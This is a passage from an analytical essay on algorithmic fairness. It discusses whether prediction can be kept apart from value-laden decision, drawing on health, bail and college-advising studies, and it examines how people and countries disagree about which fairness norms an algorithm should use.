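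Some attempts to define bias shift between the descriptive and moral senses without acknowledging it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian proposed that designers who distrust their data could assume that "we're all equal", meaning that groups do not differ in the qualities that should decide the outcome. If one group of college applicants scores 100 points lower on a test, this assumption could mean that the test underrates them, which is a factual claim. It could also mean that the test is accurate but the college should ignore differences the applicants could not control, which is a moral claim. The Gradient objects that the moral version misdescribes what colleges want. An admissions officer may want well-prepared students and a more equal society without looking for the students who were best prepared at birth.

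### From the concept to the algorithm

Even if McDowell is right that "fair" cannot be split into a neutral description and an attitude, it does not follow that moral norms are inside the algorithm.

A program can calculate what share of the people who were not arrested again had been flagged by a tool, and print 45% and 23%, without using a moral concept. A reader who calls the difference unfair is applying a moral concept to that output. In the same way, a historian needs moral understanding to judge a king's list of punishments cruel, even though the list contains only offences and numbers of lashes.

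A conclusion about the concept applies to the algorithm only with a further premise. One possible premise is that the algorithm's own task is to apply a thick concept. For example, the developers of software that removes cruel comments from a website have to decide which comments are cruel, or ask other people to label them, and those judgments become the target variable. A tool that estimates whether a borrower will miss three payments doesn't apply a thick concept, because nobody needs a moral view to count missed payments.

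Designers may also be unable to choose a target or a loss function without relying on moral values. If so, the loan tool depends on moral values too, but this claim needs separate support, such as Johnson's argument from inductive risk or Longino's doubts about whether truth-seeking standards are socially neutral. Neither depends on whether "fair" can be split into a description and a moral verdict.

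The reverse inference also fails. Even if "fair" had a neutral descriptive part, a designer could build a moral norm into a model by penalising gaps between groups. The debate about thick concepts therefore matters mainly for assessing fairness. It does not settle whether algorithms contain value judgments or where designers should put them.

### What would settle the point

McDowell's second premise is a claim about what people can do, so it should be testable. Researchers could show participants decisions that members of a community had labelled fair or unfair, without explaining the community's moral views, and then ask them to predict the labels for unfamiliar kinds of decision. If participants with opposing moral views all predicted well using only neutral facts about the cases, there would probably be a neutral pattern that engineers could measure. If they predicted well only after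 learning what the community cared about, that would support McDowell. To rule out Väyrynen's explanation, the researchers would also need to repeat the test with a word like "painful", which depends on context but is not moral.

The participants would have to predict other people's verdicts, not agree with them. Northpointe's staff could probably guess what ProPublica would say about a new risk tool, since they know what its reporters object to. A correct guess would not be evidence of a neutral pattern, because the staff could make it by imagining ProPublica's point of view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams thought that an anthropologist could follow a community's use of a word in this way. Participants who could not do this would be hard to find, because most adults already know a good deal about what other people consider unfair.

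A computer program might make a better outsider. Researchers could train one on neutral facts about past cases and the community's verdicts, then test it on kinds of decisions that were not in its training data. They would have to keep words such as "oppressed" and "deserving" out of the case descriptions, or the program could succeed by relying on moral judgments somebody had already made.

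## Whether prediction and decision stay apart in practice

To keep norms in the decision and out of the prediction, someone must choose a target variable that suits the purpose, and the person who receives the score must combine it with their own values. Researchers don't need to settle what "fair" means to test whether people do both. Studies of hospitals, courts and colleges have found failures at both steps, but poor execution doesn't prove that prediction and decision can't be kept apart.

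### A health tool that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

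The tool did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

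To isolate the effect of the prediction target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
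| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The larger change in the paper's summary, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation with the original tool. In that simulation, the researchers kept replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

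The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

### What later studies added

Better data on illness would help, but often there are none. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) asked what a modeller should do when only a stand-in for the true outcome is available. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, they trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next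 year, and more Black patients.

Extra information can do harm, as an example with arrests shows. Suppose two people each have four past arrests. Police catch half of offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, so the first committed 8 offences and the second 16. Suppose also that people's offending tends to move halfway back towards an average of 12. The first will then commit 10 offences and be arrested five times, while the second will commit 14 and be arrested three or four times. A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, even though the second commits more offences. Without the neighbourhood, it would at least rate the two equally.

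This qualifies the economists' advice to give the model every useful fact. A planner who knew exactly how arrests relate to crime could correct the fuller model's predictions, but courts rarely know this. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that modellers need a theory of how the records were produced, which they often can't verify.

Checking for a bad target may be getting easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a test that needed only 1,024 patient records to identify cost as the biased target and chronic conditions as the better one. But the researchers already knew the right answer for these data, so a new case would be a harder trial. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that the health system should have asked what the cost target measured, and for whom, before using the tool. It adds that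 offering places equally may still lead to unequal enrolment, because patients differ in whether staff can reach them and whether they trust the programme.

UCLA still uses predicted cost to select patients for a complex care programme. Its trial, *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients in Complex Care*, has a planned 5,000 participants. Each month, UCLA identifies the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs, randomly picks 250 to contact, and puts the rest on a waiting list. According to the May 2026 registry entry, the trial admits only patients with high predicted costs. It can therefore test whether the programme helps them, but not whether it would do more for equally ill patients with lower predicted costs.

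### Was the wrong thing predicted?

A defender of separation can say that the hospital tool worked as designed and that someone chose the wrong target for it to predict. The economists had said that their argument depends on knowing how the target relates to what the planner values. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) also treats the case as a fixable error in the target. On this reading, the hospital needed a more suitable prediction, and the training did not have to take fairness into account.

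This is a good defence of the training step, but it leaves a value judgement in the choice of target. Cost was a reasonable choice, since one aim of the programme was to save money. Someone who wants to prevent emergencies might choose avoidable costs, and someone who wants to help the sickest people might choose chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues think that any of the three could be justified as a measure of who would benefit. Choosing between them requires deciding what the programme is for, and that choice affects who gets a place even before anyone sets a threshold.

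The hospital also could not have repaired the choice afterwards by lowering the threshold for Black patients. That would have admitted more of them, but still in order of expected cost, so it would have passed over the sickest patients if their care had been cheap. The institution therefore has to apply its values when it chooses what to predict, as well as when it sets the threshold. The stage in between might still be neutral, but this is a weaker claim than saying that a software company can supply a neutral score to a client who then adds the norms.

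### Judges and doctors with scores

The doctors in the hospital study could apply their own judgment, because they saw the score along with other information about the patient, but they corrected very little of the score's error. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

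Judges have been more willing to depart from their tools. Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail cases in 2011. A study by legal scholar Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020), found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, say that the vast majority of places with such tools offer the recommendations only as advice, which judges frequently ignore.

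Ignoring a recommendation is compatible with separating prediction from decision, because the decision-maker sets the threshold. But a judge may have different things at stake than the public does. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* attributes ignored recommendations to the political pressure judges face when they need to win or keep their seats. A judge who fears losing an election over one notorious crime may set a much lower threshold for detention than the public would want, and a better predictive model would not change this.

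Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Their fuller study of Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that scores influenced felony sentences, though judges seemed to use them less over time. Judges also remained lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend, because courts have long regarded young people as less blameworthy. This is roughly how separation is supposed to work, with the score estimating risk and judges departing from it for a moral reason unrelated to its accuracy.

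Other departures are harder to defend. In a 2019 study of Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same rating. Stevenson said in Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. A rating can therefore be equally good evidence about both groups and still lead to unequal treatment. The word "moderate" may be part of the problem, because it leaves more room for interpretation than a probability would.

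Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky's recommendations changed while the predictions given to judges stayed the same, and the recommendations had their own effect on bail decisions. Vendors who attach advice to a score therefore take part in the decision, even if the judge is free to reject the advice.

### When the score changes the values

So far the judges' values have affected how they used the scores. It would be a bigger problem for separation if the scores changed the values. A person who sees a high score may detain a defendant because they now believe the risk is greater, which is what the score is for. But they may also start to care more about risk and less about the defendant's liberty.

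Green and Chen (2021) tried to distinguish these effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Participants made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans, with or without a risk assessment. The assessments changed both how people estimated risk and how they weighed it. In the pretrial cases, people who saw an assessment responded more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they were more cautious about risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

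The participants were not judges, and professionals with settled habits might be harder to influence. But *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports a related effect among 340 judges. The judges read about a defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and some also received a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. One explanation is that judges ordinarily treat hardship as a reason for sympathy, but see it as a sign of danger when they are thinking about risk. The cases were hypothetical, so real sentences might differ.

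Officials may also use or avoid a score for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy or the defendant. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which examines judges' worries about legitimacy, points out that scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the standing of the officials who rely on them. A judge may therefore disregard a score to protect the court's reputation, a concern that a calculation based on the costs of two errors leaves out.

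### Predictions that change the outcome

Using a prediction can change what happens, but the economists' argument treats the probability of an outcome as a fact that the model estimates and the planner then uses. Suppose a college's model gives each of 100 students a 60% chance of dropping out, and advisers contact everyone with a score above 50%. Their help prevents a third of the dropouts, so 40 students leave instead of 60. The college then retrains the model on these records. The next 100 students like them get a score of 40%, no adviser contacts them, and 60 leave.

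A risk score is ambiguous until somebody specifies what the institution will do in response. Here the risk is 60% without help and 40% with it, so both scores were correct in a sense. The mistake was to use the 40% figure to decide who needed help.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that introducing a predictive model is usually a change of policy. They want researchers to study the prediction, the decision and the outcome together, because an accurate model may not improve outcomes. In an older experiment with employment services, for example, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. A widely used sepsis warning system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, and staff may learn to ignore such frequent alerts.

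Results in education also vary. Liu and colleagues report that in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for schools suggested little or no effect. The programmes differed in many ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that predicting which students will struggle is not enough to help them.

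Past decisions can also determine who is in the records. Coots and colleagues discuss a score that hospitals use to decide which heart-failure patients need intensive care. It predicts a lower risk of death for Black patients because those in the training data died in hospital less often. This may be because Black patients with poor access to cardiologists were less likely to be admitted. Coots and colleagues warn against using the score in hospitals whose patients differ much from those in the training data.

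Feedback makes it hard to build a model once and hand it over, but it does not show that predictions contain moral norms. A forecast of traffic on a bridge depends on the toll, but the forecaster does not need a view on what the toll should be. Similarly, a modeller could estimate each student's chance of dropping out with and without help, and leave the college to decide whom to help. This requires records of what the college did for past students, which many institutions do not have. The modeller also has to know which kinds of help the college is considering, so the two have to talk before the model is built.

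Liu and colleagues also note that, without a model, agencies often rank people by fixed categories. A study of American housing vouchers found that the priority lists combined medical need, ties to the local community and ideas about who deserves help. Those lists already mixed predictions with values, so a model with a clearly stated target could make the two easier to tell apart.

### Correcting a model that somebody else owns

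Separation appeals to institutions that buy their models because it suggests they can add their own norms to the vendor's scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works at a public college in Ontario, which uses predictions to decide which new students should hear from an adviser. They had 168,550 student records from 2008 to 2023. Because they could not experiment on the live system, they built a replica, treated it as closed, and tried six published methods for making its results fairer from outside.

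The table covers 42,138 students whose records the researchers held back for testing. "Missed" is the share of non-completing students whom the system did not flag. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of successful students whom it flagged. The last three rows show three of the fixes.

| | Domestic: flagged | Domestic: missed | Domestic: wrongly flagged | International: flagged | International: missed | International: wrongly flagged |
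|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 24% | 44% | 8% | 8% | 56% | 2% |
| Change borderline predictions | 29% | 38% | 12% | 8% | 58% | 2% |
| Correct predictions that seem biased | 24% | 44% | 8% | 4% | 77% | 1% |
| Flag about half of each group | 53% | 16% | 37% | 56% | 9% | 50% |

The second fix was meant to help a disadvantaged group, but the researchers had programmed it to treat the smaller group as disadvantaged and a prediction of success as the favourable result. It therefore changed 706 predictions for international students, who were already less likely to be flagged, and the share of struggling international students whom advisers would miss rose from 56% to 77%. The fix for borderline predictions also treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. When the researchers instead favoured the group with fewer predictions of success, the second fix had no effect. The borderline fix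 reduced the gap in flagging from about 16 percentage points to under 9, but advisers would then have missed half of the struggling domestic students.

Equal flagging came closest to statistical parity and was the least practical. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Another fix narrowed the gap between the rates at which successful men and women were wrongly flagged, mainly by flagging far fewer students. The share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the measures on the college's dashboard become more equal while the errors that affect students persist or get worse.

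The study does not show that outside correction must fail. Its exact figures may not hold for a real vendor's model, and the researchers adapted some of the methods, such as equal flagging, which came from a technique designed for another purpose. Wilms and Heitz's theorem also suggests that a college with accurate scores could do better by choosing thresholds for each group, as long as it knew what it wanted to equalise.

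Nobody can choose a fix without knowing whether the college will use the list to help students or to penalise them. The college also cannot change the target variable by adjusting a threshold. That variable was whether students completed their programme in the time allowed, so it put someone who ran out of money in the same category as someone who transferred to another college. Scantamburlo and colleagues said that modellers owe decision-makers the information they need to deal with fairness. A contract that keeps the model secret makes it difficult to provide that information.

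### What would count against separation itself

An objection to separating prediction from decision in principle should still hold when the institution has chosen a suitable target, the score is a clear probability and the decision-maker is competent. The cost label, Kentucky's unequal overrides and the misdirected fixes in Ontario do not meet this test. They are evidence against handing over a score without agreeing on its purpose, checking its target or watching how people use it. Feedback means that a score must take account of what the institution will do, but a modeller can give a separate prediction for each action.

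Johnson argues that values are part of machine learning even for an ideal engineer, so mistakes by real hospitals and courts can neither confirm nor refute the argument. Of the field studies and experiments, Green and Chen's is the hardest to reconcile with separating prediction from decision, because better targets and honest vendors would not prevent a score from changing how people weigh risk. But their participants had no professional experience, and it is unclear whether the effect came from the predictions themselves or from how they were presented.

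A better experiment would use judges and first ask each of them how many needless detentions would be as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. The judges would then decide a series of cases, estimating the risk in each. Researchers would randomly give them no score, a well-designed probability, or a careless product with a vague label and a recommendation. A judge who considers a release that leads to a new crime three times as bad as a needless detention should detain people above an estimated risk of 25%. If the judge does so without a score but starts detaining people at 15% after seeing one, the judge is now acting as if such a release were nearly six times as bad.

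If only the careless product caused such shifts, a better product would fix the problem. If the well-designed probability caused them too, and judges did not endorse the change when researchers pointed it out, people would be unable to keep a prediction from altering their values. A similar experiment could test the modellers. Researchers would give teams with opposing views about crime the same data and target, then check whether the teams' moral views led them to build models that ranked defendants differently. A court could repeat the first experiment with real cases by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees a score, as a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has done.

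Even a clear shift among judges would only show that people are bad at keeping prediction and decision apart. A court could avoid the problem by having a program apply the threshold, but somebody would then have to write the court's values into the program.

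## Whose norms count when cultures and citizens disagree

To write a court's values into a program, somebody has to decide how many needless detentions are as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. People disagree about this. Those who want to keep norms out of algorithms say that engineers should not settle a question that divides the public. Their opponents reply that whatever answer the program used, some people would reject it, so any built-in norm reflects the views of only part of the public.

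A risk tool might ask defendants how many of their friends have been arrested. Two people may disagree about whether having such friends makes someone more likely to offend. They may agree on that fact but disagree about whether a court should take a defendant's friends into account. Or they may disagree about a principle, such as whether the state may ever hold people's unchosen circumstances against them. Research could settle the first disagreement but not the other two.

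### What Americans thought of the COMPAS questions

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans to find out where such disagreements begin. Of these, 196 were experienced online workers and 380 roughly matched the population. For each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects, participants rated how fair it was to use that information in bail decisions. They also rated eight properties of the information, including whether it was relevant, reliable, private or within a person's control, and whether it could cause someone to break the terms of their bail.

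Among the online workers, 95% thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges, and 71% thought it unfair to use education and behaviour at school. They were almost evenly divided on personality, which 46% considered fair to use and 44% unfair. When they rated the eight properties, they disagreed most on questions about causes.

Yet they seemed to reason in similar ways. The researchers trained a single simple model to predict whether a person would call a kind of information unfair, using only that person's ratings of the eight properties. The model was right 88% of the time for the online workers and 87% for the other group. Always guessing "not unfair" would have been right about 57% of the time for the online workers.

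Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people disagree mostly about the properties of the information, not about how to reason from those properties to a verdict. They hope better data on causes could reduce the disagreement. A defender of separation would welcome this, because scientists could then settle much of the dispute without taking a moral view.

But relevance was by far the most influential property, and "relevant" can be a moral word. Someone who thinks it wrong to judge a defendant by their friends may call the friends' records irrelevant for that reason. The rating would then already contain the moral judgment that the model was supposed to predict from it. The study also covered only Americans, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expect the shared reasoning to depend on a society's norms.

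What people consider fair may also depend on their profession. The two properties related to discrimination did not significantly help predict the Americans' verdicts. But *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Kleanthous and Kasinidou, 2025) asked 150 people with legal affiliations to define algorithmic fairness, and they often described it as the absence of discrimination. The two studies used different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

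### When people accept a gap

People's beliefs about the cause of a gap between groups affect whether they want to close it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked participants about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

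When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This preference for keeping the gap was clearest when the race with less training data had the more accurate model, so a shortage of data could not explain the gap. When the race with more data had the more accurate model, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly.

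Participants tended to rate accuracy of 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B as fairer than 88% for everyone, which is odd because equal accuracy would help Race B without hurting Race A. Few moral theories would support this preference. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point, and some may have doubted that 88% for everyone was possible. Survey answers like these are weak evidence of a considered principle. The sample was also narrow, since only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey passed all the checks, and most of those 85 knew some machine learning. The study varied accuracy, not base rates, so it does not show what people would think about groups that reoffend at different rates.

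### Comparing countries

The best-known international comparison of moral views about machines is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In results published in 2018, the researchers grouped countries into three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. But visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Each dilemma also made them choose between two sets of victims, so they could not answer that a car should ignore age or social status.

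In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States directly about fairness measures. One scenario was about hiring salespeople. To see how the measures differ, suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for 30 jobs, and 40 of the men and 10 of the women would sell well.

| What the employer equalises | Men hired | Women hired |
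|---|---|---|
| The number hired from each group | 15 | 15 |
| The share of applicants hired (statistical parity) | 20 | 10 |
| The share of good salespeople hired | 24 | 6 |

A fourth measure also required the employer to hire equal shares of the weaker salespeople. Participants chose the measure they thought most appropriate. In Japan and the United States, the most popular was hiring equal shares of the good salespeople. French participants were more likely than the others to choose equal numbers. Country affected participants' choices more than gender or religion did, and Sasaki and colleagues conclude that no single measure can apply worldwide.

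This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers included only the 1,532 of 4,000 participants who answered at least five of eight comprehension questions correctly. The share who passed was 51% in China but only 24% in France. People who did worse on these questions were more likely to choose equal numbers, so confusion may explain part of the French result. Sasaki and colleagues suggest the result reflects French universalism, the idea that all citizens are equal under the state, but universalism could also be a reason not to reserve places for particular groups.

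The researchers had expected an East-West divide, with China resembling Japan and France resembling the United States, but Japan and the United States turned out to be more alike. In each country, only 30% to 40% of participants chose the same measure for hiring, an employee award and a student art prize. For the art prize, which compared children of artists with children of other parents, many Japanese participants rejected all four measures, and some explained that a student's parents should not be considered. They objected to the choice of groups, so no formula for comparing those groups would have resolved their objection.

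People's choices can also depend on how researchers present the problem. In an experiment reported in *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2025), people given an ethical framework based on how much decisions benefit those affected chose different fairness measures from people given no framework. This would make it hard for a developer to identify a national view of fairness, such as a French one, to build into an algorithm.

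### The same facts and different principles

Research on income gives clearer evidence of disagreement over principles. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* describes an experiment in which two people did a job and one received all the pay, six dollars. A third person then decided whether to redistribute the money. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from this kind of experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. People cared much more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it, and countries differed mainly over whether inequality due to luck is fair. Many people in the West accept inequality based on merit but not on luck. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, most people in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance.

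Beliefs about how people get rich do not fully explain these differences. In an earlier experiment, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden gave Americans and Norwegians identical choices and complete information about the source of the inequality and the cost of redistribution. The two groups still differed significantly in their views of fairness.

The same disagreement could arise over a loan. Suppose a model correctly gives two applicants a 35% risk of default, one because a factory laid them off and the other because they spend recklessly. Someone who accepts the effects of luck may refuse both. Someone who cares about merit may want a more generous threshold for the laid-off worker. As the economists would predict, the two can use the same score and disagree only about the decision rule. But the person who cares about merit also needs to know why each applicant is a risk, so that principle affects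 which facts the bank has to collect.

### Groups and records that do not travel

People who share a principle may still need different measures in different countries. Sasaki and colleagues did not ask French participants about their ethnicity because French law restricts collecting such data. Without those records, an auditor could not repeat ProPublica's comparison in France, even if everyone there agreed that false positive rates should be equal. The researchers also avoided scenarios about race, partly because the majority and minority groups differ between countries.

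In a 2021 interview study, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues argued that an audit designed for American racial groups would miss caste, a major source of disadvantage in India. Records can also misrepresent people who rarely go online or who share a phone with their family. American proposals often assume that someone will notice a harmful system and challenge it through journalists, regulators or courts, but the people most at risk may have little access to any of these. Changing the groups in a formula would therefore fix only part of the problem.

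### Whether disagreement makes fairness relative

These differences may be local versions of a single concept of fairness. Hart's distinction between the constant and varying parts of justice fits this view. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* reports a comparison of AI policy documents in which justice and fairness varied less across regions and cultures than other principles did, though this may show only that the words are popular everywhere. On this view, an Indian audit by caste and an American audit by race could apply the same principle in different circumstances. A local version could also be wrong, for instance if it protected every disadvantaged group except the lowest caste.

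Relativists hold instead that each community's own standards determine what is fair there, and that no further standard could show them to be mistaken. The variation in belief found in the surveys does not prove this, because some of those beliefs could be wrong. People once disagreed about whether bad air caused cholera, and some of them were wrong. Some moral disagreement also comes from disagreement about facts or from differences in circumstances, as with shared phones. The experiment with Americans and Norwegians is better evidence for relativism because it held the facts constant, but either group might be mistaken about luck, or fairness might permit both views.

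Relativists also have to say which community's standards count, since people within each country disagree. If the majority's standards always determine what is fair, a reformer who calls those standards unfair is wrong by definition. Surveys therefore can't settle what is fair, though this doesn't prove that there is a universal standard.

The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that each social good, such as medical care, money or political power, has its own rule of distribution, which depends on what the good means to the community. If a community understands medical care as something people need, it should go to those who need it, and giving the rich better care would wrongly let wealth determine treatment. On this view, fairness depends partly on the community, but a community can still act unfairly by violating its own understanding of a good.

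Wielinga uses this idea in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness* to choose between fairness measures. One example is an algorithm that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. If benefits should be distributed according to need, wrongly withholding them is a very serious harm. The agency should therefore keep wrongful flags to a minimum and, as an approximation, equalise their rate between groups. Amsterdam also chose to equalise wrongful flags for its welfare model. Another measure could be appropriate for jobs, which might be distributed according to competence.

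Wielinga admits that large, diverse societies may not share an understanding of each good. People who disagree about whether benefits are for the needy or for those who have paid into the system will get different answers from Walzer's method. Race and gender are also hard to fit into the theory because nobody distributes them, although distributing benefits by race would violate a rule that benefits go to those in need.

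### Reasons that everyone could accept

People who disagree about what is fair might still agree on what counts as a good enough reason. The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with different religions and moral outlooks can support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Reuben Binns applies this idea, called *public reason*, to algorithms. As Benton (2022) explains in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, Binns wants those who use an algorithm to justify it to the people it affects by appealing to values they can all accept. A bank could defend its model by showing that it predicts repayment and respects equal opportunity, but not by appealing to its owner's religion. People can ask for a justification of the model's goal and training data even if nobody can understand how it works.

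Benton objects that public reason is not neutral, because it starts from liberal values such as toleration and freedom of conscience. It therefore offers no basis for agreement with societies that reject these values, and it also excludes some citizens of liberal societies. One example is a social media post declaring that Allah is the only God and all others are false. A moderation algorithm built on liberal values might remove the post as intolerant, and later generations might consider this discrimination. Benton wants each generation to audit the values it takes for granted.

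Benton is right that public reason has moral content, but overstates how much it excludes. Someone can believe that only one religion is true and still think that the state should let people practise others. Citizens of a liberal society therefore don't have to concede, as Benton claims, that there is more than one moral truth. They only have to accept a rule about the use of power. An audit would also rely on moral values, because the auditors would need their own to decide which inherited ones were harmful.

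### Imposing a norm and leaving one out

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* uses the idea of public reason to criticize much of the research on fairness. People who call an algorithm biased are usually demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. According to the paper, regulators, ethics committees and activists may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Most definitions of bias assume that inequality is bad in itself and that contributing to an unjust situation is always wrong, but reasonable people can reject both. The paper concludes that when theories of justice conflict, the most permissive reasonable one should set the standard for calling an algorithm biased.

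The main example is screening for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Trained staff detect 90% of serious cases, while an algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Egalitarians will object to the new gap, but people who think justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone need not object to it. The paper therefore says regulators should not call the algorithm biased. If it detected only 89% of serious cases in that ethnic group, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and using it on everyone would be objectionable under every reasonable theory of justice.

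A disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would persist between well-motivated people who reason flawlessly from equally good evidence. Many of the disagreements that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found would fail this test, because better evidence about causes could resolve them. The difference between Americans and Norwegians is a more plausible example of reasonable disagreement.

The eye-disease case is persuasive, since the algorithm helps everyone and withdrawing it would be levelling down. But leaving a norm out can also impose a standard on people. The paper describes a bank that lends less often to members of an ethnic minority because discrimination at school and work has left them less able to repay. If regulators may not demand a change, the bank's own standard determines who gets a loan, and the applicants might reasonably reject that standard too.

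A defender of the paper could reply that refusing a loan is different from telling someone what morality requires. The bank makes a choice about its own money, while the regulator tries to direct the bank's conduct. This is a real difference, and it may justify some restraint by regulators. It matters much less when the decision-maker is the state. A court that jails a defendant is using force, and it owes the defendant a justification. The court has to put its threshold somewhere, and reasonable people may reject any threshold it chooses. The paper's rule limits what critics may demand of the court but does not tell the court what to do. (A government that demands neutral AI has a similar problem, because it must first decide what counts as neutral.)

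The rule may also fail its own test, because telling regulators and activists not to call an algorithm biased is itself a moral demand. An egalitarian could reasonably deny that the least demanding theory should apply whenever people disagree, since applying it favours whoever benefits from the existing arrangement.

### Who should choose

If neither surveys nor public reason can identify the right norm, somebody still has to choose one. The users of a system, such as judges and loan officers, know the individual case, which is a reason to let them choose. But judges who pick different thresholds will treat similar defendants differently, and a bank that chooses its own norm has an interest in the result.

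*Developers* understand the technical options better than anyone else, but nobody elected them, and a vendor's choice can spread to every court or country that buys the product. They may also judge fairness differently from most people. *I think this is fair* (2025), an interview-style study of 26 people without AI expertise, found that participants assessed fairness differently from how experts usually do. The legally affiliated participants in Kleanthous and Kasinidou's survey held the company that used or owned a system accountable when the system was unfair. This suggests that an institution that leaves the choice to an outside supplier cannot expect the public to blame the supplier.

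*Affected people* know how an error harms them, but they include defendants and possible victims of crime, who may want opposite things. A poll about formulas would be a poor way to consult them, since more than 60% of Sasaki and colleagues' participants failed the comprehension test. It would be better to ask about concrete outcomes, such as how many people a court should wrongly detain to prevent one assault.

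Legislatures have the best claim to settle disagreements of principle, because they decide in public and voters can replace them. They can specify which groups a fairness rule protects and whether institutions may favour a disadvantaged group. But a majority can choose a norm that harms a minority, and legislators can't anticipate every threshold when they write a statute.

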